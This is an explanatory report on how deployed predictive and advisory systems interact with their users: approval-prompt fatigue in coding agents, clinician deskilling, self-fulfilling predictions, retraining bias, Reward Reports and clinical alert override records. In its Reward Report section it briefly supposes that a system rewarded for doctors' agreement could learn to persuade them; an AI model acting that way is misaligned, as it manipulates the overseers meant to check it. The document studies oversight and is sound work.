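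Anthropic tested attention more directly by paying 1,053 professional testers to do coding work and replacing one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 of them (13.6%) blocked it. The blocking rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The decline may reflect alert fatigue, but it compares different people, because each tester saw only one dangerous command. Those who reached 50 prompts may have clicked quickly from the start. The testers also had no code of their own at risk. Anthropic published the figures to justify replacing most prompts with an automatic check, which is a reason for someone else to repeat the experiment.

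Changes over months are harder to interpret. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while people with around 750 sessions used it in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users.

Anthropic interprets this as a shift from checking every step to watching the work and stepping in when necessary. That is plausible, but people who approve each step have less need to interrupt, so the rise in interruptions doesn't show that experienced users catch more mistakes. Only 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or a correction, and another 17% came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. People who stay for 750 sessions may also have been more trusting to begin with. *From Delegation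 to Action Approval* (2026) points out that researchers know little about whether programmers who review an agent's code carefully are equally careful about the actions it asks to take.

Raji and Liu cite a finding by Wong and colleagues that even a small number of bad sepsis predictions can cause alert fatigue. The number of alerts may therefore be a poor guide to how much hospital staff can handle, because a few false alarms could do more damage than many correct ones.

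### Does skill fade?

Colonoscopy is well suited to studying skill loss. Software can mark possible polyps on the screen while a doctor examines the bowel, and researchers can count the polyps the doctor finds when the software is off.

*Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) reviews a study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. In the three months before the software arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of colonoscopies. In the three months after, the figure was 22.4% for colonoscopies they did without it. After adjustment for differences between patients and doctors, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower.

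Isolating the effect on doctors' skill would require a comparison with similar doctors who had never used the software, because a before-and-after comparison also picks up anything else that changed. Zhou notes that the two groups of patients differed, that the study didn't report how long doctors spent looking, and that some of the later patients may not have been randomly assigned to go without the software. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, adds seasonal variation as a possible cause. The number of advanced adenomas found per colonoscopy hardly changed (0.062 before and 0.063 after), but they were too rare for the study to rule out a moderate decline.

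If the loss is real, it also affects how to interpret earlier trials. Budzyń and colleagues ask whether the software looked good in some of them partly because doctors who had used it did worse without it.

A later Norwegian trial found no such loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after use of the software. The researchers counted colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

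| Doctors | Before | With software | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors' apparent lasting improvement comes mostly from which of them did the later procedures. If each doctor had repeated their rate from before the software was introduced, the group's rate after its removal would have been 35.8%. Pedersen and colleagues allowed for differences between doctors and found no significant change.

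For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp were 7% lower after the software was removed than before, with a confidence interval from 24% lower to 12% higher. The Polish estimate of the drop falls outside that range, but it is also imprecise and concerns a different kind of growth. The experienced Norwegian doctors also found no more polyps with the software than without it, so they may never have come to depend on it. The less experienced doctors were still learning, and their last phase came on average about 17 months after their first, so ordinary progress could have hidden a loss of skill.

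A three-year Japanese study by Okumura and colleagues also found that detection held up when doctors worked without the software. But a letter about it, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), points out that examinations without the software found more large adenomas and more than twice the rate of invasive cancer. The letter suggests that the software may distract doctors with trivial growths. Such distraction would do harm while the software was in use, so a study that measured only doctors' performance after its removal would miss it.

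Randomised experiments avoid the before-and-after problem. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, 2026) describes several, involving 1,222 people in total and tasks such as mathematical reasoning and reading comprehension. People performed better while they had AI help, but afterwards they did worse on their own and were more likely to give up. This is good evidence of a short-term effect, but it may not apply to doctors performing colonoscopies, because giving up may be a matter of patience rather than skill, and a doctor can't abandon the procedure halfway through.

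### When a model learns from its own effects

Wang and Baiocchi assume that the model stays the same throughout a trial. In practice, engineers retrain models as patients and treatments change, usually on records from when the model was already influencing care.

Suppose a model alerts staff when a patient's risk of deteriorating is above 30%. One group of patients has a risk of 40% without treatment, and treatment halves it. If staff treat 80% of the flagged patients, the hospital records deterioration in $0.8\times20\%+0.2\times40\%=24\%$ of them. If staff treat only 20%, it records 36%. In general,

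$$r_{\text{recorded}}=r\,(1-a\,e),$$

where $r$ is the untreated risk, $a$ is the share of patients treated, and $e$ is the fraction by which treatment lowers the risk.

Suppose engineers retrain the model each year on the latest records without accounting for treatment, and staff treat people in this group only if the alert appears.

| | Staff treat 80% | Staff treat 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded risk in year 1 | 24% | 36% |
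| Alert in year 2 | Stops | Continues |
| Recorded risk in year 2 | 40% | 36% |
| Alert in year 3 | Returns | Continues |

The patients and the treatment are the same in both columns, so any difference in what the model learns comes from adherence alone. The alert disappears whenever staff treat more than half of the flagged patients. At the hospital where staff follow the alert more often, an average of 32 in 100 of these patients deteriorate over the two years, compared with the 24 who would have deteriorated if the engineers had kept the old model.

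One hospital's adherence can also affect patients at another. If a company trains a single model on both hospitals' records, and 60% of the patients come from the first, the pooled risk is 28.8% and the alert stops firing at both.

Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2020), in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*, analyse this process for cases in which people's response changes gradually with the score instead of switching at a threshold. With repeated retraining, the score can swing between two values, as in the first column, or settle. For instance, if staff treat a share of patients equal to the predicted risk, a score of 40% leads to a recorded risk of 32%, then 33.6%, and eventually 33.3%. The final score includes the effect of the treatment it prompts, so it is accurate for patients who receive that much treatment, but a doctor who reads it as the risk without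 treatment will underestimate the danger.

Swings occur when a change in the score shifts recorded risk by at least as much in the opposite direction. More effective treatment and more responsive staff both make this more likely.

The error can also distort a model's estimate of how harmful a cause of illness is. Liley and colleagues give the example of a drug that raises the risk of emergency admission. A good model identifies the drug, doctors take patients off it, and fewer patients end up in hospital. A new model trained on who was originally taking the drug and who was later admitted will underestimate how dangerous it is.

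### Accurate predictions that do harm

The alert is self-defeating, since a successful response prevents what the model predicted. Other predictions help cause the outcome they predict. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical hospital that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer patients with advanced cancer. The hospital builds a model that predicts survival from how fast a tumour grows, and reserves radiotherapy for patients with the best outlook. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withholds it from the people it would have helped.

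In an invented example, 60% of patients with slow-growing tumours survive for six months with or without radiotherapy, while for fast-growing tumours the figure is 40% with it and 20% without. Everyone used to be treated. Under the new rule, patients with fast-growing tumours go untreated, so their survival rate falls from 40% to 20%. More patients die, but the model now separates survivors from non-survivors more accurately. If the two groups are equally large, its AUC, the usual measure of how well a model discriminates, rises from 0.60 to 0.71. The AUC is the chance that the model ranks a random survivor above a random non-survivor, counting ties as half.

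A change in the AUC therefore means nothing without knowing how doctors use the model and what they did before:

| Who gets treatment under the new rule | Earlier practice | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients at high risk | Treat nobody | Harm | Benefit |
| Patients at high risk | Treat everybody | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients with a good outlook | Treat nobody | Benefit | Harm |
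| Patients with a good outlook | Treat everybody | Harm | Benefit |

van Amsterdam and colleagues derive this table for two groups of patients and for doctors who follow the rule exactly, so partial adherence could blur it. They also prove, in the same setting, that a model is useless for the decision if its predicted risks match the recorded ones both before and after deployment. The alert shows why. It predicted 40% and the hospital recorded 24%, and the prediction was wrong only because staff acted on it. A hospital that monitored accuracy alone would see the sharpest fall where staff responded best, and might withdraw a model that was working.

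Retraining can strengthen a self-fulfilling prediction. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) describes a simulation in which favourable decisions raised people's chance of a good outcome by 20% and unfavourable ones lowered it by the same amount. The model began without bias, but after about 10,000 steps of decisions and retraining, it overestimated one group's underlying chances by about 0.2 and underestimated the other's by about as much. Zhao warns of the same pattern in health care, where a group given fewer resources can appear to benefit less, which can seem to justify giving it even fewer.

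### Remedies and what they cost

The easiest remedy is a full log, like the one described for the invented ward, that records the recommendation, the decision and the delivered action separately. At the responsive hospital, engineers would see from such a log that staff had treated 80% of the flagged patients, so the 24% figure was not the risk of leaving those patients untreated.

Dropping the treated patients and retraining on the others isn't enough, as Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2022) warn in *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating*. Suppose the patients with an average risk of 40% are two equal groups, one at 60% and one at 20%, and staff can tell them apart although the model can't. They treat the sicker half and bring its risk down to 30%. A model trained on the untreated half learns a risk of 20%, so the alert stops. A simple comparison of the two halves would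 even make treatment look harmful, since the treated half's risk is still higher. *Measuring Model Performance in the Presence of an Intervention* (2025) describes the same dilemma in testing a model, where treated cases distort the outcomes and untreated cases are a biased selection, as with selective labels in court.

Causal correction works backwards from observed outcomes to estimate the risk without treatment. If a randomised trial has shown that treatment halves the risk, the engineers can double the treated half's 30% to 60%, average it with the untreated half's 20%, and recover 40%. This works only if the log is accurate and the trial result applies to these patients. Without a log, engineers at the responsive hospital might guess that staff treat 30% of flagged patients. They would then correct 24% to only about 28%, and the alert would still stop. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues add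 that such methods need either more detailed data or simplifying assumptions, such as that the underlying risk isn't changing. Engineers usually retrain a model because that risk is changing.

Running the model silently, as in the silent trials of sepsis systems, avoids the guesswork because recommendations that nobody sees can't affect care. Before launch, the main drawback is delay. Once the model is in use, a silent run means pausing a system that may be helping. At the responsive hospital, a pause would lead to 16 more deteriorations for every 100 patients the alert would have flagged.

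A holdout set limits that cost to some of the patients. The hospital randomly chooses people who receive usual care without a score, and trains the next model only on them. If each of these $n$ patients bears an average cost $k$ from having no score, and each of the remaining $N-n$ bears a cost $c/n$ because a model trained on $n$ cases is imperfect, the total is

$$k\,n+(N-n)\,\frac{c}{n},$$

which is lowest at $n=\sqrt{cN/k}$. A population four times as large needs a holdout set only twice as large, so big health systems can do this more cheaply per patient than small ones.

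Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues applied a more detailed version of this approach to a score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that aspirin can help prevent. Their two methods put the best size for the holdout set, the group whose doctors don't use the score, at 10,271 and 13,313 women, with almost the same number of expected cases over five years (8,172 and 8,164). Women in the holdout set would have a higher risk than if their doctors had used the score. The researchers argue that refusing to hold anyone out can be less ethical, because an inaccurate model then affects everybody. Their argument is stronger for a score that is becoming less accurate than for one that still works well, and it doesn't settle whether patients should have a say. If a randomised trial is already under way, its control group can provide the same kind of data without withholding the score from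 anyone else, but the group may be too small for precise estimates.

Hospitals that won't withhold scores can compare patients just above and just below the alert threshold, who should be similar except for the alert. *Designing a quasi-experiment to study the clinical impact of adaptive risk prediction* (2025) adapts this method to models and thresholds that change during use. A patient with a 12% risk might qualify for treatment early on, when the threshold is 10%, but not later, when it is 15%. The method estimates the effect of qualifying for treatment rather than receiving it, so the estimate depends on how often staff follow the rule.

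Holdout sets and pauses are also reliable only if staff who have used the system give the same care without it as they did before it was introduced. If years of alerts have weakened their ability to spot a deteriorating patient, patients without alerts will do worse than they would have before the system existed, and the new model will overestimate risk. If the alerts have taught staff what to look for, the model will underestimate risk. A hospital could avoid this by keeping some wards off the system from the start, but patients on those wards would go without its help for as long as the comparison lasted.

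## Reward Reports as a way to deliberate over feedback

A complete log of recommendations, decisions and doses helps patients only if someone reads it, asks what has changed and has the authority to act. Gilbert and colleagues designed the Reward Report for this kind of review. The people responsible for a system write down what they want it to achieve and what they assume about its setting. They then return to the document at agreed times to compare those assumptions with what has happened.

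### Three kinds of feedback

Gilbert and colleagues distinguish three ways in which a system and its surroundings affect each other. In *control feedback*, the current situation affects the next action. On the invented ward, a higher glucose reading leads the model to recommend more insulin, although its dosing rule stays the same. In *behaviour feedback*, data change the policy, which is the rule itself, as when engineers retrain the model on last year's doses and readings.

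*Exogenous feedback* is change in the wider setting that a deployed system causes but does not model. For example, hospital managers might cut the specialist diabetes team because the model seems to make it unnecessary, which would leave fewer people able to spot a wrong dose. Designers could in principle add such effects to the model if they had rich enough data and a long enough time horizon. But Gilbert and colleagues conclude that some exogenous feedback will always remain, which is their main reason for wanting people to keep reviewing a system after launch.

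A doctor's override can affect all three kinds of feedback. It interrupts control feedback that morning, because the patient gets 10 units instead of 14. It becomes part of behaviour feedback if engineers retrain the model on the result. If doctors gradually learn to trim every recommendation, their new habit counts as exogenous feedback, unless the model's state includes it. The scheme has no separate place for a person who can decline the action, so anyone writing a Reward Report on an advisory system has to add one.

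### What goes into a report

| Part | What the designers record |
|---|---|
| System details | Who runs the system, since when, and whom to contact |
| Optimisation intent | The goal, performance metrics, oversight metrics and known failures |
| Institutional interface | Responsible agencies, stakeholders, explanations and recourse |
| Implementation | The reward, the algorithm, the flow of data and the limitations |
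| Evaluation | Test results, and how far they apply to the system in use |
| System maintenance | The review schedule, update triggers and changelog |

*Oversight metrics* are measures that people watch but the system isn't rewarded for, such as differences in performance between groups of people. The rate at which doctors override recommendations should be an oversight metric, since a system rewarded for doctors' agreement could learn to persuade them.

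Under *stakeholders*, designers name the people whose interests the system affects and describe their role in later versions of the report. Under *recourse*, they explain how those people can contest a decision. An override gives a doctor recourse against a bad recommendation, but it doesn't help a patient who thinks the doctor was wrong to accept a recommendation.

*Update triggers* are events that prompt a review before the next scheduled one, such as a metric crossing a safety threshold or a group exercising its right to demand an audit. The *changelog* records each change, the reason for it and what the operators have learned. Gilbert and colleagues see the changelog as the main difference between Reward Reports and other documentation.

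In an imaginary example of the changelog, Project Flow guides self-driving cars to try to smooth traffic at a motorway exit near Oakland. In April, officials notice that the system slows diesel vehicles, and they start to count these separately. At a scheduled meeting in May, they see that far fewer diesel vehicles are using the exit, but they change nothing. In June, residents of nearby Emeryville complain about noise and dirty air from diesel vehicles on their streets. Officials consult the earlier changelog entries, work out that the system has led these vehicles to avoid the exit, and set up a task force.

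The changelog helps the officials explain the harm after residents discover it. Even in this invented story, the people at the meeting have the right metric in front of them but do not recognise the problem until residents complain.

### Why not a model card or an impact assessment?

A *model card* is a short document that describes a trained model's intended use, test results and limitations. *RiskRAG* (2025) describes model cards as a standard that regulations and large technology companies have endorsed, although their sections on risk deal mostly with technical limitations. A card for the ward's dosing model could list its accuracy for different age groups, but two hospitals with different order forms and very different override rates would receive the same card.

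Gilbert and colleagues argue that a new card for each version wouldn't be enough, because cards don't record why designers chose a method, what they expected it to do, or what evidence would change their minds. *Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems* (Mehta, Rogers and Gilbert, 2023) adds that cards suit single models better than systems with many parts. The best-known card covers a program that detects smiles in photographs. A chatbot may combine a language model with several safety filters, and a separate card for each part would reveal little about how the parts behave together.

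*Algorithmic impact assessments* have the opposite weakness, according to Mehta and colleagues. They consider effects on people but leave out the design choices that could explain them. In a Canadian assessment of a tool that reads employee reviews, officials mostly answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether the stakes were very high. China requires companies to describe their algorithms in short written answers. Two researchers read part of the filing from Weibo, a social network, and found it so general that someone who knew nothing about the algorithm could have guessed it.

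Mehta and colleagues trace these problems to American environmental impact statements, which often ended up justifying projects instead of holding anyone accountable for their effects. But they admire the requirement that agencies answer every public comment. This takes a lot of staff time, since a single statement in 2020 drew about 59,000 comments.

### The BlenderBot 3 report

Meta opened its research chatbot BlenderBot 3 to adults in the United States in August 2022. Users could give each message a thumbs up or down, and Meta planned to retrain the model on their feedback. Gilbert and colleagues wrote a Reward Report on the chatbot, using documents Meta had published and correspondence with its designers.

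The exercise showed that Meta had not published clear information on how often it would retrain the model, which measures of success mattered most, what the chatbot would have to say before Meta took it offline, or who could veto its public use. Gilbert and colleagues also left the section on measurement blank.

Their most useful observation was that most messages received no rating, so users might be flagging only the most striking ones, and the chatbot could be inappropriate much more often than the flags suggested. Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, later published figures that support this suspicion. Users had flagged 0.10% of the chatbot's messages as inappropriate, while paid reviewers judged 1.1% of a sample inappropriate, about 11 times the rate. Individual flags were also unreliable, since reviewers rated as good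 46% of the messages that users had flagged as inappropriate.

This is modest evidence that working through the questions can expose a weak measure before anyone has the numbers. Meta was already comparing users' ratings with reviewers' ratings, so that check did not come from the report.

The report on BlenderBot 3 doesn't record any harm found after launch, although one had become public within days. Hearing (2022), in *Meta asked users to test its A.I. chatbot*, reported that the chatbot was repeating Jewish stereotypes and seemed unsure whether Joe Biden was president. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 278* dates the antisemitic remarks to 7 August, and Meta AI (2022) acknowledged "offensive responses" the next day. Five months later, Gilbert and colleagues wrote that a major public controversy could prompt an update. They discussed scandals involving other chatbots but not the one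 involving BlenderBot 3, and their changelog noted only that the chatbot hadn't been updated.

The example can't show that Reward Reports reveal hidden harms, because users and journalists found this harm without one. The harm was also largely foreseen, since Meta had warned users to expect offensive remarks. However, the example is a demonstration by outsiders, so it would be unfair to judge it as if it were Meta's own operating record.

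### An invented report for a dosing adviser

The following entries show what a hospital might write about an insulin-dosing adviser. The hospital, the numbers and the events are invented. In the first six weeks, doctors on two wards receive 1,000 morning recommendations and override 200 of them.

**Oversight metric: override rate by ward and age**

| | Patients under 75 | Patients 75 and over |
|---|---|---|
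| Diabetes ward | 40 of 400 (10%) | 10 of 100 (10%) |
| Surgical ward | 30 of 200 (15%) | 120 of 300 (40%) |

The overall rate of 20% hides the 40% rate among older surgical patients. Splitting the figures only by ward (10% and 30%) or only by age (12% and 33%) would still partly hide it. A rate as high as 40% suggests that the model is missing something about these patients, or that their doctors distrust it.

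The table can't show which explanation is right or whether the overrides helped. It shows even less about harm from advice that doctors accept. The 10% override rate on the diabetes ward could mean that the doses are good or that the doctors have stopped checking them.

**Oversight metric: recommended and delivered dose**

In the older surgical group, doctors accepted 180 of 300 recommendations, but nurses withheld 18 of the resulting injections because the patient wasn't eating. So only 162 patients (54%) received the recommended dose, although the order system shows 60% acceptance. When doctors overrode a recommendation, they lowered the dose in 108 of 120 cases.

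These figures could show that the recommendations are too high for this group and that nurses are quietly correcting some of them. Engineers would also know from the figures which doses to use when they retrain the model. The figures can't show what would have happened to the other patients at the full dose.

**Update trigger**

*Staff hold a review within a week if the override rate changes by at least 10 percentage points between reports in any group with 100 or more recommendations.*

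This trigger would catch a sudden loss of confidence after a bad software update, or a sudden fall in overrides, which could mean that doctors have become careless. But it would miss a slow decline, such as a fall from 20% to 8% over four periods at 3 points per period, so the hospital should also compare each period's rate with the rate at launch.

The trigger would also produce false alarms. In a group with 100 recommendations per period and a steady underlying override rate of 20%, the observed rate would change by at least 10 points by chance about 9% of the time. With ten such groups, about six in ten reports would contain at least one false alarm, and staff might start to treat the reviews as a nuisance.

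**Changelog**

| Version | Entry |
|---|---|
| 1.0, at launch | Assumes that patients eat breakfast soon after the morning dose, as they did in the pilot on the diabetes ward. Expected override rate: about 10% on every ward. |
| 1.1, after six weeks | Withdraws the assumption for the surgical ward, where many older patients are fasting or feel sick. Nurses will record whether each patient is about to eat, and the adviser will suggest no mealtime dose for those who aren't. If missed meals explain most of the overrides, the rate in this group should fall below 20% by the next review. |

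Suppose a surgical nurse, a pharmacist, a doctor and an engineer wrote the second entry after reading the doctors' reasons for overriding the model. Doctors mentioned missed meals in 84 of the 120 overrides. The group then looked at the recommendations doctors had accepted and found seven patients whose glucose had dropped too low after they received the full dose and ate nothing. Seven cases would barely affect the hospital's average glucose reading, and a log of overrides would not include them.

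The new entry could still be wrong, since doctors may type "not eating" because it is the quickest reason to give. That is why the entry includes a prediction that could turn out to be false. Gilbert and colleagues similarly want designers to record what they expect from a change so that others can check it later. The changelog also doesn't show what doctors would have prescribed without the adviser, or whether they are losing the ability to set doses themselves. The hospital would have to collect separate evidence on both.

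### Does the method suit advice?

Gilbert and colleagues consider Reward Reports best suited to settings where results are clear and automatic, and the results of a recommendation on a ward are neither. If dangerously low readings become rarer after an update, the new recommended doses may be safer, or doctors may have started to reduce them. If the changelog recorded only the update and the readings, the engineers would get the credit in both cases. Recording override rates and delivered doses as well would help to separate the two explanations.

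In their earlier white paper, Gilbert and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning is a useful way to think about automation whether machines, engineers or both make the decisions. This answers part of the objection, because a company whose engineers repeatedly adjust a model towards a goal resembles a learning system. But those engineers are pursuing the system's goal, whereas a doctor who rejects a recommended dose may have a different goal or have information the model doesn't.

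The Project Flow example shows how easily designers can overlook this difference in a report. The system only recommends how fast each car should accelerate, and the car may not follow the recommendation exactly. The hypothetical designers treat these departures as random noise in their simulation, and none of their oversight metrics counts them. That may be reasonable for cars, but a hospital that did the same would discard the 120 overrides that led its staff to discover the missed breakfasts. The template has room for information about overrides, but designers have to think to include it.

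### Who writes the report, and who reads it?

Designers have an interest in making their own systems look good, so Gilbert and colleagues argue that Reward Reports should be part of external oversight, with third parties able to audit design choices and people able to contest them in court. In the Project Flow example, two city departments can review and challenge the system every six weeks. Nathan Lambert, who co-wrote the proposal, goes further in Hugging Face's *Brief introduction to RL documentation*, writing that the burden of documenting many important systems falls on the public because they belong to largely unregulated companies.

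The Reward Report for BlenderBot 3 shows the limits of having outsiders write these reports. Its writers had less reason than Meta to flatter the chatbot, but they couldn't find out how often Meta would retrain it. A credible report probably needs both insiders, who have the information, and independent outsiders with a legal right to see the records.

Even people who write a Reward Report honestly may treat it as paperwork. Winecoff and Bogen (2024), in *Improving governance outcomes through AI documentation*, examined 37 proposed frameworks and 22 papers with evidence about how documentation works in practice. They found little direct evidence that documentation improves outcomes. Under time pressure, staff copied text from documents about other systems or left questions unanswered, partly because good documentation did little for their careers.

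Documents also go out of date. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) notes that documentation often stays the same while the model changes, and *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026) calls the resulting mismatch "code–document drift". Winecoff and Bogen point out that software can't easily fill in the reasons behind a decision. The parts that matter most for managing risk may therefore go out of date first.

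Gilbert and colleagues' answer is to combine scheduled reviews, triggers and a changelog. But someone still has to hold the reviews, and Mehta and colleagues concede that Reward Reports do not track performance over time well. They suggest sorting users' comments by standard measures and feeding the results into regular updates. *Blueprints of Trust* (2025) proposes a related solution for *system cards*, which describe a whole AI system, by having software generate them whenever developers release a new version. Software could fill in a hospital's override rates and delivered doses in the same way, leaving staff to write about assumptions and reasons. This would keep the figures current, but people might not read them.

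The entries could also carry consequences. According to *Policy Cards* (2025), existing documents mostly describe systems and don't set binding rules for their use. A hospital could make its trigger binding by hiding recommendations for the affected patients until the review is complete. Staff would find that hard to ignore, but patients who were benefiting from the recommendations would go without them in the meantime.

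### Use since 2022

There is little public evidence that organisations have adopted the method. The project's page for a June 2022 workshop, *Building Accountable and Transparent RL*, listed a set of example reports and a list of improvements to the template as planned outputs. Gilbert and colleagues' project site has an undated advertisement for an intern to help build reports. Lambert's citation of the original white paper in his book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) doesn't show that anyone has used the method.

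Winecoff and Bogen list a 2023 framework by Gilbert and colleagues, evidently Reward Reports, as having had only a "feasibility analysis". Someone had filled in the template, but nobody had tested it with practitioners. The same is true of 26 of the 37 frameworks in their review.

Gilbert and colleagues wrote all four of the published examples themselves. One is imaginary, and the report on MovieLens, a film recommender, reconstructs its changelog from a published history of the site. The changelog records that MovieLens stopped requiring new users to rate 15 films after its operators found that this took almost seven minutes on average and that 12.6% of people never finished. The operators made this change before anyone wrote a Reward Report about it. Some company or hospital may be privately keeping a Reward Report on a system it runs, but none has published one that shows whether the reviews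 changed anything.

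## What override records and group discussion have revealed

Hospitals and child-welfare agencies already produce the kind of feedback that people reviewing a Reward Report would discuss. Doctors type reasons for dismissing alerts, and caseworkers talk about risk scores in meetings. If discussing feedback can reveal unforeseen harms, these records should contain examples. To support that claim, an example must show that people found something routine monitoring had missed. Somebody must also have fixed the problem for patients or families to benefit.

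### Angry comments about broken alerts

Hospital software often interrupts doctors with alerts, such as when a patient's potassium is dangerously low. Many alerts come from fixed rules written by people rather than from a model trained on data. Doctors who dismiss an alert can often type a reason, but these comments don't usually reach the people who maintain the rules. At Partners HealthCare in Massachusetts, a student researcher noticed by chance that some of the comments sounded furious.

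In *Cranky comments*, Aaron, McEvoy and colleagues investigated whether the anger was justified. Over 22 months, 282 rules produced alerts, and 120 of these received at least 10 comments. One reviewer read up to 50 comments for each of the 120 rules and compared them with patients' records and the rule's logic. A second reviewer checked the conclusions. They called a rule broken if it had fired at least once contrary to its own logic. They found 62 broken rules and 13 others that worked as written but ignored important information in the patient's record. Together these made up 27% of all the rules in use.

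One of the broken rules warned about low potassium in patients taking the heart drug digoxin. It also fired when the laboratory had entered a word such as "hemolyzed" (a damaged sample) instead of a number. After the hospital corrected the rule, its alerts fell from 977 to 474 a week. Another rule recommended a beta blocker for patients already taking one, carvedilol, because the software listed that drug in a different class. A third recommended blood tests for patients who used cyclosporine only as eye drops.

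The content of doctors' comments was a better guide to which alert rules were faulty than how often doctors commented. When Aaron and colleagues ranked the 120 rules by how often an alert drew a comment, 8 of the top 20 were faulty, fewer than the 12 or 13 expected from a random choice. When they ranked the rules by the share of comments containing angry words or punctuation, 16 of the top 20 were faulty.

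Override comments could reveal a rule that had been broken since its first day and fired at a steady rate, which Partners' other monitoring tools couldn't detect because they tracked changes in how often a rule fired. This is good evidence that override records can expose faults that a standard metric misses. But the team that maintained the rules had corrected the beta-blocker rule before the researchers investigated it. In an earlier collection of 68 alert faults from American hospitals, staff had discovered only 5 through override comments. They most commonly discovered faults through ordinary reports, such as calls to the help desk.

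The study is weaker evidence for deliberation because one person did most of the reading and the two reviewers discussed only the rules they disagreed on. They also didn't measure harm to patients, and they called a rule broken after a single wrong alert. They could confirm a fault by comparing the alert with the written rule, but a dosing model that learned from data has no written rule to check. If a doctor typed "dose too high" in response to such a model, reviewers would have to work out whether the model or the doctor was wrong.

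### People who accept bad advice leave no comment

Override comments come from people who rejected the advice. If the advice was wrong, they avoided the mistake, and the patients at risk were those whose doctors accepted it. Suppose two faulty rules each give wrong advice 200 times, and one in ten doctors who override it type a reason:

| | Doctors usually notice the fault | Doctors rarely notice the fault |
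|---|---|---|
| Wrong alerts overridden | 160 | 40 |
| Comments | 16 | 4 |
| Wrong alerts accepted | 40 | 160 |

The second rule causes four times as many mistakes but produces a quarter of the comments. With four comments, it would have fallen below Aaron and colleagues' cutoff of ten, as 162 real rules did. A hospital can partly make up for this by starting with the comments and then checking the patients whose doctors accepted the same alert, which is how staff on the invented ward found seven patients with low glucose.

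Wright, Hickman and colleagues found in *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions* (2016) that alerts that fail to fire are particularly hard to detect. Nobody can comment on an alert that never appeared, so a patient whose doctor relied on that alert could be harmed without any record in the override log.

Many overrides also have no useful reason on record. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* examined about 4.2 million overrides at two Saudi hospitals. The reason staff chose most often from the menu was "physician approved override", which doesn't explain why the physician approved it. Staff typed their own text in fewer than 0.5% of cases, and 68% of those entries were nonsense, such as a single letter.

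Even when the recorded reason for an override is readable, it may not concern the quality of the advice. In *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, doctors overrode 742 of 1,243 alerts about blood pressure in patients with kidney disease. Their most common reason was that they would measure the blood pressure again. In some of their 98 written comments, they disagreed with the recommendation or explained that the patient couldn't tolerate the drug, but in others they left the decision to another physician.

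### Finding a fault and fixing it

After the study, Partners began sending the team that maintains its alerts a daily email of every override comment, with the angry ones highlighted. The study's 36,369 comments averaged 25 characters and came to about 55 a day, so one person could read them all. Larger collections may need software. *Why do users override alerts?* used a language model to summarise 3,919 comments on eight alerts at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. A summary saves time but could omit the only comment that describes a rare and dangerous fault.

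Alerts can be hard to change even when records show that users almost never accept them. For *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support*, Khan and Schnipper (2026) interviewed 22 people at Brigham and Women's Hospital in 2023 and 2024. The information systems team reviewed rarely accepted alerts each month, but to change or retire one, the team had to return to the committee that had approved it, and the committees were often reluctant. The health system retired at most two alerts a month out of thousands. The clinicians who received the alerts took no part in these reviews, and one clinical leader said they could report problems only through the comment box.

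The interviews also showed that administrators considered an alert successful if it worked as designed, while clinicians wanted it to improve their patients' care. A sepsis alert could satisfy the administrators even though the doctors who saw it every day found it useless. Khan and Schnipper studied one hospital and mostly one department, and they don't report how many faults the daily emails helped to fix. Still, their findings suggest that collecting more comments won't help much if nobody has the time and authority to change the alerts.

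In 2020, Vanderbilt University Medical Center started a programme called Clickbusters, which its *VUMC Clickbusters program helps reduce EHR alerts* (2022) describes as a grassroots effort to reduce alert fatigue. Staff followed ten steps for each alert. According to *Using AI-generated suggestions from ChatGPT to optimize clinical decision support*, these included reviewing data and clinical evidence, discussing improvements with the people affected, and testing the changes.

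*Clinician collaboration to improve clinical decision support* (2022) reports that the hospital started with 419 alerts, which fired 488,425 times a week and interrupted someone 42,982 times. The evaluation described the changes to alerts and compared how often they fired before and after the programme. Fewer interruptions benefit staff, but a drop in how often alerts fire doesn't show how many harmful alerts the discussions uncovered.

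### A spike that a dashboard couldn't explain

The Mayo Clinic offers a clearer example of discussion adding to what a metric shows. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues, 2025) describes how a small team there used dashboards to examine about 1,500 interruptive alerts from the first half of 2023. Eleven of them accounted for nearly half of all overrides. One, which warned that a patient's isolation precautions didn't match their infection, had risen sharply in April.

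The team showed the most overridden alerts to a panel of more than 30 clinicians, managers and technical staff. The panel could explain most of them in one session, but it wasn't familiar with the isolation alert. A technical group then checked how the alert worked and found no errors or recent changes. A second group, which included clinicians and managers from the site with the most overrides, identified several likely causes. Around the time of the spike, Mayo had stopped requiring everyone to wear masks against COVID-19. The alert also interrupted bedside nurses, many of them new, with work they considered the job of infection-control staff.

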